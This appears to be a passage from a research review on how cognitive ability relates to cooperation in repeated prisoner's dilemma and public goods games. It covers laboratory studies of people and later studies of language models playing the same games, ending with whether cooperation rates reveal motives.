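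Such bets are unlikely to explain most of the difference between high and low scorers at Warwick. With the Irvine payoffs, defecting was the better choice for anyone who expected fewer than one further round. At Warwick, it was better only for someone who expected fewer than 0.09 further rounds, and so was almost certain that the match was over.

Low scorers also made more of these defections at Warwick, but at Irvine end-timing was, if anything, more common among high scorers. In the 2022 version of the paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko wrote that higher scorers were more likely to do it, but in the 2026 version they wrote only that higher scorers may be. The online students in the upper half did it in 3.2 matches on average and those in the lower half in 2.5, which is too small a gap to establish a difference. Researchers could separate bets from slips more directly by checking when defections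 happen, since only bets should cluster around the expected length of a match.

### Human and computer partners compared

The Irvine experiments had no human partners for comparison. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, compared human and computer partners in Paris, using a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. One player chose between a safe option and one that paid €10 if the partner made the sensible choice, which was also best for the partner. In one version of the game, the safe option paid €8.50 and the other option paid €6.50 if the partner chose badly. In a harsher version, these amounts were €9.75 and €3. Some people played ten rounds with a new person each time. Others played with a computer that they knew would always make the sensible choice, so they were certain to get €10 if they gave up the safe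 option.

Hanaki and colleagues gave 140 of these players a 16-item Raven test. Players in the top third relied on a human partner in an average of 5.8 rounds out of ten, and on the computer in 8.8. For the bottom third, the figures were 5.0 and 5.4. Each player had only one kind of partner, so these figures compare similar groups rather than the same people with different partners.

High scorers seem to have been reluctant to rely on human partners because they doubted that the partners would choose sensibly. They had good reason for doubt in the harsher version, where relying on a partner was worthwhile only if at least 96 per cent of partners chose sensibly, and 92 per cent did. In the milder version, the threshold was 57 per cent, and 81 per cent chose sensibly. Yet the correlation between test scores and relying on a partner in that version was only 0.06 with humans, compared with 0.57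 with the computer. Low scorers must often have had another reason for playing safe, because many did so even when there was no risk. They may not have been thinking about the partner at all. Hanaki and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which some players ignored their opponent's payoffs.

Computer partners can thus help researchers distinguish poor reasoning from reasonable doubts about other people. But researchers can learn little from them about how people treat one another. A player cannot let a computer down or be hurt by its defection, and has little reason to forgive it. The Irvine computer also never learned or went back to cooperating, so nobody could teach it to cooperate, as high scorers may have taught their partners at Warwick.

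Duffy and colleagues argue that people would be unlikely to make fewer mistakes against human opponents, who are harder to predict. That is plausible for mistakes in calculation, but people may pay closer attention when their choices affect someone else. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that how much people cooperated depended on the type of computer opponent. People played online against algorithms that either imitated human players or maximised profit, and the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their behaviour better against the profit-maximising type. Results from games against Grim Trigger may therefore not apply even to other computer opponents.

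## Public goods games and games with a leader

Most of the evidence on ability and cooperation comes from two-player games, where a player who stops cooperating punishes only one person. When several people share a common fund, a player who stops contributing also hurts those who kept contributing. Ability still affects behaviour in such groups, but it seems to do less to sustain cooperation.

### Sharing a common fund

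Kawamura and Tse (2021), in *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, used a public goods game like the one in the Italian experiments, except that the same four players stayed together for a whole match. Each player has 10 points and contributes all or nothing to the fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each contribution therefore gives all four players 5 points and leaves the contributor 5 points worse off.

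Each player finishes the round with 20 points if all four contribute and 10 if nobody does. If three contribute, they get 15 each and the free-rider gets 25. The game is therefore a four-person prisoner's dilemma.

The only way to punish a free-rider in this game is to stop contributing. The free-rider then loses 5 points a round, but so does each of the other two contributors, who may mistake the punishment for more free-riding and stop contributing too. The problem gets worse as groups grow. Henrich and Boyd (2001) write that in groups much larger than ten, cooperation is virtually impossible to maintain through reciprocity and kinship alone.

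Group size also affects when cooperation is worth trying. Suppose that players use Grim Trigger and stop contributing for good once anyone else fails to contribute. A free-rider then gains 5 points once and loses 10 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3. That would also be true in a pair with the same stakes. Risk dominance is harder to achieve in a group, because Grim Trigger pays off only if all three partners cooperate conditionally. If each is equally likely to do so or to always defect, the chance of this is 1/8. Contributing in the first round costs 5 points and may gain 10 in each later round, so it pays on average if

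5 ≤ 1/8 × 10 × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.8.

In a pair the chance would be 1/2, and the threshold would be 0.5.

### Four continuation probabilities

Kawamura and Tse had 172 students at Kansai University in Japan play this game with δ set to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9. Cooperation was an equilibrium at all four values, but Always Defect was risk dominant at 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.8, neither Always Defect nor the cooperative strategy was risk dominant. Each student played nine or ten matches at a single value of δ, and the groups changed after every match.

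In the first five matches, students decided in each round whether to contribute. For the remaining matches, Kawamura and Tse used the strategy method, in which players write a plan in advance and the computer carries it out. Students said whether they would contribute in the first round and after each of the eight possible outcomes of a round (their own choice combined with zero to three contributing partners). Kawamura and Tse could therefore tell strategies apart even when nobody defected, which was not possible at Heidelberg. But the plans could depend only on the previous round.

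After the game, students took a 16-item Raven test. The table compares students who answered at least 12 items correctly with the rest, adjusting for age, sex and field of study. The second column shows the share of conditional cooperators at which Grim Trigger breaks even, calculated as above. The columns on contributions cover only the first five matches, and those on plans cover only the later ones. Under a lenient plan, a student keeps contributing when one or two partners have not. Under a forgiving plan, a student can return to contributing after a punishment. Many plans were both lenient and forgiving.

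| δ | Share of conditional cooperators needed | Contributed in first round, higher and lower scorers | Contributed over all rounds, higher and lower | Lenient plans, higher and lower | Forgiving plans, higher and lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91% | 24% and 40% | 21% and 41% | 14% and 19% | 15% and 19% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 26% and 33% | 23% and 30% | 7% and 13% | 6% and 15% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 45% and 40% | 30% and 26% | 16% and 21% | 17% and 19% |
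| 0.9 | 38% | 49% and 39% | 28% and 19% | 26% and 13% | 25% and 11% |

Higher scorers contributed less than lower scorers at δ = 0.4 and more at δ = 0.9, much like the reversal in pairs. Kawamura and Tse's results section describes the gap at 0.4 as not significant, but their regression table and discussion show that it was significant. At 0.9, higher scorers contributed significantly more over all rounds, but the difference was not significant in the first round.

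As in the Osaka experiment with pairs, higher scorers adapted more to the game. Their first-round contributions rose from 22 per cent at δ = 0.4 to 51 per cent at δ = 0.9, while lower scorers' rose from 34 to 41 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. Over all rounds, lower scorers contributed less often at 0.9 than at 0.4, probably because longer matches gave cooperation more time to break down.

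### Why leniency is useful and risky

Higher scorers were about twice as likely as lower scorers to submit a lenient or forgiving plan at δ = 0.9, but not at any lower value of δ. Leniency makes some sense in a group of four, because if one person free-rides and the other three keep contributing, each contributor gets 15 points, more than the 10 they would get if everyone stopped. Players using Grim Trigger give up those 5 extra points in every later round. But leniency also rewards free-riding. If three players always tolerate one free-rider, the fourth earns 25 points a round by free-riding, compared with 20 by contributing.

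The finding is less secure than the significance tests suggest, because they treat each plan as independent although most students submitted five. Only 40 students played at δ = 0.9, 22 of them higher scorers. If each had submitted the same plan every time, the 13-point gap in leniency would have a margin of error of about 24 points. The true margin is probably smaller, since students probably changed their plans sometimes, but the result needs repeating. Kawamura and Tse also simulated every possible group of four in each session. At δ = 0.9 this produced nearly 2.8 million choices, enough to make even a one-point difference look significant, although they all came from the same 40 students.

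Higher scorers did not earn more from cooperating. In the first five matches at δ = 0.9 they earned 12.0 points a round and lower scorers 12.8, a borderline significant difference. Lower scorers also benefited from higher scorers' contributions, because the groups were mixed and everyone received an equal share of the fund. Kawamura and Tse plan to group students by score, as Proto and colleagues did at Warwick, to see whether higher scorers can sustain cooperation among themselves.

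Even players who were willing to cooperate had little chance of success. Kawamura and Tse estimate that a little under half of the students at δ = 0.9 used cooperative strategies in the first five matches, so the chance that all three of a student's partners did so was about one in ten. Contributing in the first round was still a reasonable gamble, because it meant giving up 5 points for the chance to gain 10 extra points per round over an average of nine further rounds. But a sensible player who tried it would usually stop contributing soon afterwards. In the later matches at δ = 0.9, higher scorers contributed 43 per cent of the time in the first round but 9 per cent over all rounds, while lower scorers contributed 22 per cent of the time in the first round and 12 per cent over all rounds.

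### Twenty rounds and one

Results differ in fixed-length games. *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, a 2026 conference paper by Mekvabishvili, describes two public goods games of 20 rounds. When all players started with the same endowment, more intelligent players contributed less and expected others to contribute less. When some players were richer than others, this pattern disappeared. Among the rich players, the more intelligent ones kept their contributions steadier. More intelligent players, rich or poor, also had steadier expectations of what the rich would contribute.

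Only an abstract of the paper seems to be public, and it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The two games may have differed, or the second may have had too few players to detect the pattern. The abstract also doesn't specify whether groups stayed together or what players knew about the length of the game, though players usually know this in such games.

If they did know it, the result with equal endowments contrasts with the ten-round games between pairs, in which ability went with slightly more cooperation or made no difference. Group size could explain this. With Kawamura and Tse's payoffs and a fixed 20 rounds, Grim Trigger would beat Always Defect in a pair if a player expected just 3 per cent of the others to be conditional cooperators, compared with 30 per cent in a group of four. An able player who expects few conditional cooperators might therefore cooperate in the pair but not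 in the group.

Lohse (2014), in *Smart or Selfish*, found that students who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test contributed more in a one-shot game with groups of four at Heidelberg. Among the 108 students in the standard version, those who answered all three test questions correctly contributed 73 per cent of their money on average, compared with 44 per cent for those who got none right. This is the opposite of what we would expect from able, selfish players, who should have even less reason to contribute when a game is played only once.

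Another 64 students played with computer programs, so their contributions helped nobody. In these games, the top scorers contributed only about 25 per cent and the bottom scorers 36 per cent. Higher scorers therefore contributed much more when other people benefited than when nobody did. Most of the lowest scorers' contributions may have come from confusion about the rules. A seven-second time limit removed the link between test scores and contributions in the standard game.

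Other one-shot studies found different results. Lohse cites an experiment in which strict free-riders had higher reflection scores than people who cooperated. In *Explaining Public Goods Game Contributions with Rational Ability* (2018), American students who rated themselves as more logical and analytical contributed less, but scores on the Wonderlic intelligence test had no clear relationship to contributions. These self-ratings may reflect how people like to make decisions more than how well they reason.

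### When one player moves first

A leader who contributes first gives the other player a chance to respond in the same round. Drouvelis and Pearce (2023), in *Leadership under the shadow of the future*, studied this with 190 students at Exeter and Birmingham, half leaders and half followers. In each round, both players had 20 tokens and could contribute any multiple of five. Each contributed token paid each player 0.75 tokens. If both contributed everything, each earned 30 tokens, and if neither contributed, each kept 20. If one contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor earned 15 and the other 35.

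The continuation probability was 0.75. Students wrote a complete plan for a single match, without practice or feedback, so differences in learning during the experiment could not affect the results. Leaders chose their first contribution and answered 25 questions about how they would respond to earlier contributions. Followers answered 25 questions about later rounds and five about the first. All students took a 36-item Raven test.

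Leaders had good reason to contribute. A leader who contributes everything rather than nothing earns an average of 40 more tokens over a match if the follower reciprocates, and 5 fewer if the follower never contributes and the leader then stops. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if at least 11 per cent of followers are conditional cooperators. If both players moved at the same time, the threshold would be 17 per cent, because a player could then gain once by defecting on a cooperator. Only 13 of the 95 followers planned to free-ride, so a leader who free-rode would probably have earned more by contributing.

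Nine leaders free-rode: six of the 42 with Raven scores at or below the average and three of the 53 with higher scores. Drouvelis and Pearce estimate that each additional correct answer on the Raven test made a leader about 1 percentage point less likely to free-ride. Among followers, each additional correct answer lowered the chance of playing Grim Trigger by about 1.5 percentage points. About half of the students in each role used something like Tit-for-Tat, and ability did not clearly affect that share.

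These estimates depend on very few people. Only five followers played Grim Trigger, all with scores at or below the average. If ability made no difference, all five would score this low about 3 per cent of the time, but the study tested 13 combinations of role and strategy, so one or two such results could easily be due to chance. Drouvelis and Pearce suggest that followers with higher ability avoid Grim Trigger because they see that permanent punishment would reduce their own earnings, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

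To estimate the effect on group outcomes, Drouvelis and Pearce had a computer match every leader's plan with every follower's plan for four rounds, which made 9,025 games. Pairs with two higher scorers contributed and earned more than pairs with two lower scorers. The leader's score seemed to matter more than the follower's. Replacing an average lower-scoring leader with an average higher-scoring one would raise the follower's contribution by an estimated 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 20, depending on the statistical controls. The same change in the follower would raise the leader's contribution by 0.1 to 0.4 tokens.

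The simulation makes these effects look more certain than they are. When Drouvelis and Pearce estimated the effect of leaders' scores on followers, they accounted for each follower appearing in 95 games, but not for each leader also appearing in 95. The effects are also modest, so they offer little support for the suggestion that employers could use Raven tests to select cooperative staff.

### Horizon, punishment and expectations

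Differences in the length of the game, how easily players can punish a free-rider, and what players expect of one another could help explain these results. The evidence is clearest for length. Kawamura and Tse changed δ while keeping the payoffs and group size the same, and higher scorers' first-round contributions more than doubled between the lowest and highest values of δ. The students at different values of δ were not perfectly matched in age or field of study, but the statistical analysis adjusted for both. Length cannot explain why the one-shot studies disagree.

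The role of expectations is harder to isolate. The more intelligent players in Mekvabishvili's study may have contributed less because they expected others to contribute less, or they may have planned to free-ride and assumed that others would do the same. Drouvelis and Pearce asked players what their partner would contribute in the first round and found no significant difference by ability. They conclude that differences in beliefs did not cause the differences in strategy. But a leader's decision to free-ride also depends on how the leader thinks the follower would respond to a generous contribution, and they did not ask players about that.

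None of these experiments isolates the effect of the difficulty of punishing a free-rider. The games with leaders had two players and the Japanese games had four, but they also differed in payoffs and order of moves. A direct test would use the same payoffs and δ for pairs and larger groups, and let some of the larger groups fine individual free-riders. If able players struggle to sustain cooperation in groups because they cannot punish one person without hurting the rest, being able to fine free-riders should help them sustain it.

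## Language models in the same games

Researchers have had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the prisoner's dilemma since at least 2023. They describe the rules in a prompt, ask for a move and add the outcome to the next prompt. One advantage over experiments with people is that the same model can often play with and without extended reasoning, in which it writes out many intermediate steps before answering. Recent models show part of the pattern seen in people. In the best comparison, they almost always defected in a one-shot game and mostly cooperated in an indefinite one. Extended reasoning has less consistent effects, and the wording of the prompt sometimes matters more than the payoffs.

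### One-shot and indefinite games

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play the same dilemma as a one-off game and as a repeated game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning (counted as two models), the smaller Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o, from 2024. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator 0. The researchers labelled the moves A0 and A1 in the prompt and told each model to maximise its own points. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself, three times per pairing.

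In the repeated version, the prompt gave an 80 per cent probability of another round and listed the last three rounds. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium if that probability, δ, is at least 0.5, and risk dominant if it is at least 2/3. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight.

Each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2, so the cooperation rate is the average score minus 1. The models averaged 1.10 points in the one-shot game and 1.77 in the repeated one, so they cooperated about 10 and 77 per cent of the time.

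GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the one-shot game and accounts for most of the 10 per cent, since the other five models almost always defected. In the repeated game, the other five must have averaged at least 72 per cent cooperation, even if GPT-4o cooperated in every round. The newer models therefore changed their play by around 70 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 50 at most. This resembles the result in Osaka, where higher scorers adjusted more to the game than lower scorers did. However, GPT-4o was the only older model, and it differs from the others in many ways besides ability.

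GPT-4o's cooperation in the one-shot game was also partly due to poor play. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where the model worked out that one move was always better but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

The researchers also varied δ, both when models kept the same partner and when they met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent moves. The second column gives the share of conditional cooperators at which Grim Trigger breaks even with a fixed partner.

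| δ | Share needed | Cooperation, same partner | Cooperation, new partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43% | 86% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 77% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 84% | 32% |

The lack of a trend with a fixed partner may be reasonable, because if most opponents are conditional cooperators, cooperating is worthwhile at all three values of δ. A better test would include values below 0.5. With changing partners, cooperation fell as δ rose, contrary to theory, but another version that showed longer chains of past partners found no steady trend. The models seem to respond to whether the game has a future, but not to how long that future is likely to be.

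Repetition raised cooperation less in a larger group, as it had for people. In a three-player public goods game, cooperation rose only from about 3 per cent in the one-shot game to 33 per cent at δ = 0.8. Grim Trigger breaks even in that game if half of the other players are conditional cooperators, compared with a quarter in the two-player game.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever model earned the most. As they switched, cooperation in the two-player dilemma disappeared when the game was played once and rose to about 98 per cent when it was repeated.

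*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) also found that GPT-5.2 cooperates in indefinite games, this time with human partners. The study recruited 234 people, most of whom played seven matches against the model at δ = 0.8. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten matches. Its play was closest to Tit-for-Tat, although it punished defection for longer than people did. When the players could not chat, it almost never defected first, while its human partners cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds.

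### Earlier models

Older models responded less to the length of the game. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more than people in repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates almost regardless of δ or the reward for cooperating. They also report that GPT-4 did not respond to δ when Akata and colleagues tested it for *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 defected for good after its partner defected once, much like a player using Grim Trigger.

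*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. It compared matches of exactly one, two or four rounds with indefinite matches of the same expected length. Dal Bó's students cooperated 9 per cent of the time at δ = 0 and 38 per cent at δ = 0.75. The models also cooperated more when there might be another round, but changed their behaviour less than the students did.

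All of these models have successors, and the *CoopEval* results suggest that some of the findings are out of date. But the newer models' responses to δ are not clearly better calibrated. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) describes a repeated trust game with δ between 0.70 and 0.95. Cooperation was near its highest when δ was about 0.925, and at higher values of δ some models did better and others worse.

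### Games with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma specified exactly ten rounds and labelled the moves with random letters. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and a lone cooperator earned nothing. Opponents included programs playing fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect.

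Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares these two models with Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso sometimes attributes the rates to the prisoner's dilemma and sometimes to a wider group of cooperation games, so they may cover more than one game.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
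| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in round one 87 per cent of the time, still cooperated more than half the time in round nine, and always defected in round ten. A selfish and competent player would choose this plan, as in the ten-round game at George Mason. With Affonso's payoffs, the plan earns more than always defecting if at least about 5 per cent of opponents are conditional cooperators.

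By the same calculation, GPT-5 Nano played badly even if its only goal was to maximize its own payoff. It defected from the start even though its opponents included Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger, which would have rewarded cooperation.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have treated the last round like any other. If about 59 per cent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, its usual responses to cooperation and defection would produce the 57 per cent cooperation rate observed in round ten. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied backward induction.

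The overall cooperation rates are not directly comparable because the models faced different opponents. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, usually in one match per opponent. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against one another. A conditional cooperator cooperates less when it meets more defectors, so different opponents may explain part of the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 40 per cent) and the larger Claude models (69 to 72 per cent). Affonso suggests instead that cooperation increases with a model's capability. Different opponents cannot explain the contrast between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, because the two responded very differently to a partner who had just cooperated.

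Comparisons among the 16 models that played one another avoid this problem and show no consistent trend towards cooperation or defection. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. If greater ability had a uniform effect on cooperation in this game, the two series should have moved in the same direction.

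These shifts also make it risky to generalise about a developer's models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated dilemmas between models and classic strategies. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's stayed highly cooperative even when this badly hurt their results. Affonso's 2026 results for small models look almost like the reverse.

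The newest model in any of these studies seems to be GPT-5.5. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), copies of it cooperated 95.4 per cent of the time over five rounds, compared with 77.9 per cent for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. Even if every copy of GPT-5.5 cooperated throughout the first four rounds, at least 77 per cent of moves in the last round must have been cooperative. This is evidence of how GPT-5.5 plays when it knows the game is ending only if the prompt identified the fifth round as the last.

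Researchers have sometimes overlooked this condition. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared cooperation with the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known end. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts did not mention the length. The revised version corrects this and treats the cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent as consistent with equilibrium play by models that expected the game to continue.

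### With and without extended reasoning

Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) raised the concern that reasoning makes models selfish. According to the second paper's subtitle, reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that training models to reason makes them less cooperative.

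In Tewolde and colleagues' own results, however, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning and Qwen3-30B also defected in one-shot games. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, turning off extended reasoning would not remove its influence. The table shows the comparisons in which the same model played with and without extended reasoning.

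| Model | Game | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | One-shot | almost always defects | almost always defects |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten known rounds | 28.5% cooperation | 26.5% cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten known rounds | 39 to 40% cooperation | 39 to 40% cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Indefinite, δ = 0.8 | 1.77 points a round | 1.77 points a round |

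Reasoning made almost no difference in any of these games. Cooperation could still have differed where earnings were equal, as in the last row, but a large difference in play would probably have affected earnings.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared three small reasoning models with two small models without extended reasoning. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of four programs, two generous and two exploitative. The reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the exploitative ones. The other two models showed no such difference, and one of them, Llama 3.1, tended to keep cooperating after its partner defected.

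The reasoning models also passed up cooperation that would have earned them more points. One of them, Qwen3-8B, often wrote out a calculation for a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the effect of the current move on the partner's later moves. Low scorers at Warwick may have made a similar mistake when they defected against a cooperative partner, although Qwen reached it through explicit reasoning.

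Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score. For Qwen3-8B, the gap in cooperation between generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 points. One of their tables overstates the effect because it compares Qwen's result after the reminder with the average of all three reasoning models before it. The reminder may have hinted at the desired answer, but it did not simply make the model cooperate more with every opponent, since cooperation with exploitative opponents still collapsed quickly.

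Jung and colleagues also found that, in single-round games with no information about the partner's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the other models 20 per cent, the opposite of the usual one-shot result. This is hard to reconcile with the single-round calculation, which should lead to defection here. The two groups contained different models from different developers, so extended reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

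Kang (2026) avoided that problem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* by using one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, with three ways of choosing a move. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it predicted the partner's next move and then chose its own, a method Akata and colleagues had tried earlier. In the third, it inferred the partner's strategy from the history, and the procedure simulated future rounds to find the best reply.

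For each method, two copies of the model played 20 matches against each other. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and nothing if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 5 points and the cooperator lost 5. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, after which there was a 75 per cent chance of another round. In rounds 190 to 200, the first two methods never produced the cooperative pattern Kang was looking for, while the third produced it 99.5 per cent of the time.

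This is the clearest evidence that looking several rounds ahead can make a model more cooperative, while looking only one round ahead may not. However, the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told the model to expect its partner to follow it, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out such a strategy, not whether it would find one. Part of the planning also came from the simulation procedure, so a model that reasons freely might not look ahead in the same way.

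Language models sometimes fail to cooperate for reasons other than their own gain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tasks in which a model lost nothing by helping another agent, yet more capable models sometimes helped less. These tasks were not dilemmas, because a selfish agent had no reason to refuse. Tiny rewards for helping changed the behaviour of models that had understood the task but not helped.

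### Recognising the game

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat a familiar answer instead of working one out. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this directly on four Llama and Qwen models. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time, whatever the payoffs and even when the prompt stated the equilibrium. When the researchers renamed the moves Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two.

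Many of the other experiments used neutral labels. Tewolde and colleagues used A0 and A1, Affonso used random letters, and Akata and colleagues used F and J. The large difference between one-shot and repeated play in *CoopEval* therefore can't come from the word "cooperate". But neutral labels don't fully disguise a game. Payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 have been standard since Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and a model might recognise them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is common in training data.

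A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) sets out such a test. One version of each game has a new description and shifted numbers. In another, cooperating in the repeated dilemma is the better move whatever the partner does. A model that works from the payoffs should then always cooperate, while one that still plays as people do in the ordinary dilemma is repeating a learned pattern.

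### Sensitivity to wording

Details of the prompt can change how much a model cooperates, even when the game stays the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports significant differences in cooperation when instructions for the same payoffs were worded differently and when the history of play was presented in different ways.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of 12,000 pairs with prompts in five languages, found that multiplying every payoff by the same amount changed how much models cooperated. The effect varied by model and language. It occurred even though scaling changes neither the equilibria nor the share of conditional cooperators needed, since both depend only on ratios.

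Some models' cooperation also depends on how many past rounds the prompt includes. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout, playing without reasoning, cooperated almost 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma at every length of history from 0 to 80 rounds. In another dilemma, it cooperated 0.7 per cent of the time with two rounds of history, 99.3 per cent with three and 0 per cent with five, swings that no theory of repeated games would predict.

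Cooperation rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The cooperation rates of 95 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano come from different prompts as well as different models. Comparisons within one study that vary only the horizon or the use of reasoning are more reliable, although a different prompt might still change the size of the effect.

### Whether points matter to a model

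Students in laboratory experiments are paid for the points they earn, but a language model has no use for money. Tewolde and colleagues therefore told each model to maximise its total points, so their results show how well models pursue an assigned goal. Another model classified the written reasoning and found that the most common justifications were maximising one's own score and playing an equilibrium strategy, as expected from that instruction. A prompt that set no goal, or asked for the highest joint score, might produce much more cooperation in the one-shot game. Affonso planned to compare different goals but did not do so on a large scale.

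Models respond to payoffs in some sense, whether or not points matter to them. In another of Kang's experiments, the prompt left out the payoffs, and the model had to learn them from noisy scores after each round. With the planning method, it still followed the cooperative pattern in the prisoner's dilemma 73 per cent of the time near the end of the match, compared with 15 per cent when it predicted only the partner's next move and zero when it answered directly. But the planning method was built to pursue a high score, so this result gives little evidence of what the model would do with points if nobody had told it to collect them.

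## What a cooperation score says about motives

The experiments with people weaken the inference that a language model is well disposed towards its partner if it cooperates in most rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also weaken the further inference that it is likely to treat people and other AI systems well outside the game. By the end of the longer Warwick game, hardly any high scorers were playing Always Defect, whereas most high scorers in the shorter game were. The two games had different players, but all were students at the same university, and there is no reason to think one group was much kinder than the other.

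### Generosity and cooperation in people

In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) directly compared people's cooperation with their generosity. They studied 278 of the Harvard participants whose moves a computer sometimes reversed. In each round, a player could pay 2 units to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. Afterwards, each participant played a dictator game, dividing $6 with a stranger from a later experiment. People who give more in such games also tend to give more to charity and to return money from misaddressed envelopes, so the amount given is a reasonable measure of cooperative disposition.

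More generous people cooperated more often, but only in the sessions where the partner gained 3 units. Cooperation could not be an equilibrium there, so a self-interested player had no good reason to cooperate. In the other sessions, generosity predicted neither how often people cooperated nor how readily they forgave a defection. If anything, people who kept more of the $6 were slightly less likely to play Always Defect. Those sessions had 206 people, probably enough to detect a strong link but possibly too few to detect a weak one.

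Most participants rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the partner or doing the right thing. Dreber and colleagues describe two experiments in which other researchers varied whether people knew they were in the last round and concluded that most people were selfish.

Expectations and habit can also raise cooperation. In the Harvard games, people who attributed unexplained defections to error cooperated more, although they had not been more generous with the $6. Habit may explain some of the high scorers' cooperation at Warwick. A low cooperation rate is just as ambiguous, because players who mean to cooperate make errors.

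### How the mix of games changes the score

Suppose a planner that cares only about its own points cooperates in 90 per cent of indefinite games and 5 per cent of one-shot games. A kind but careless agent always intends to cooperate but makes the wrong move 40 per cent of the time, so it cooperates in 60 per cent of both types of game. The table shows each agent's average score on two tests of ten games each.

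| Games in the test | Planner | Kind but careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 indefinite, 2 one-shot | 73% | 60% |
| 2 indefinite, 8 one-shot | 22% | 60% |

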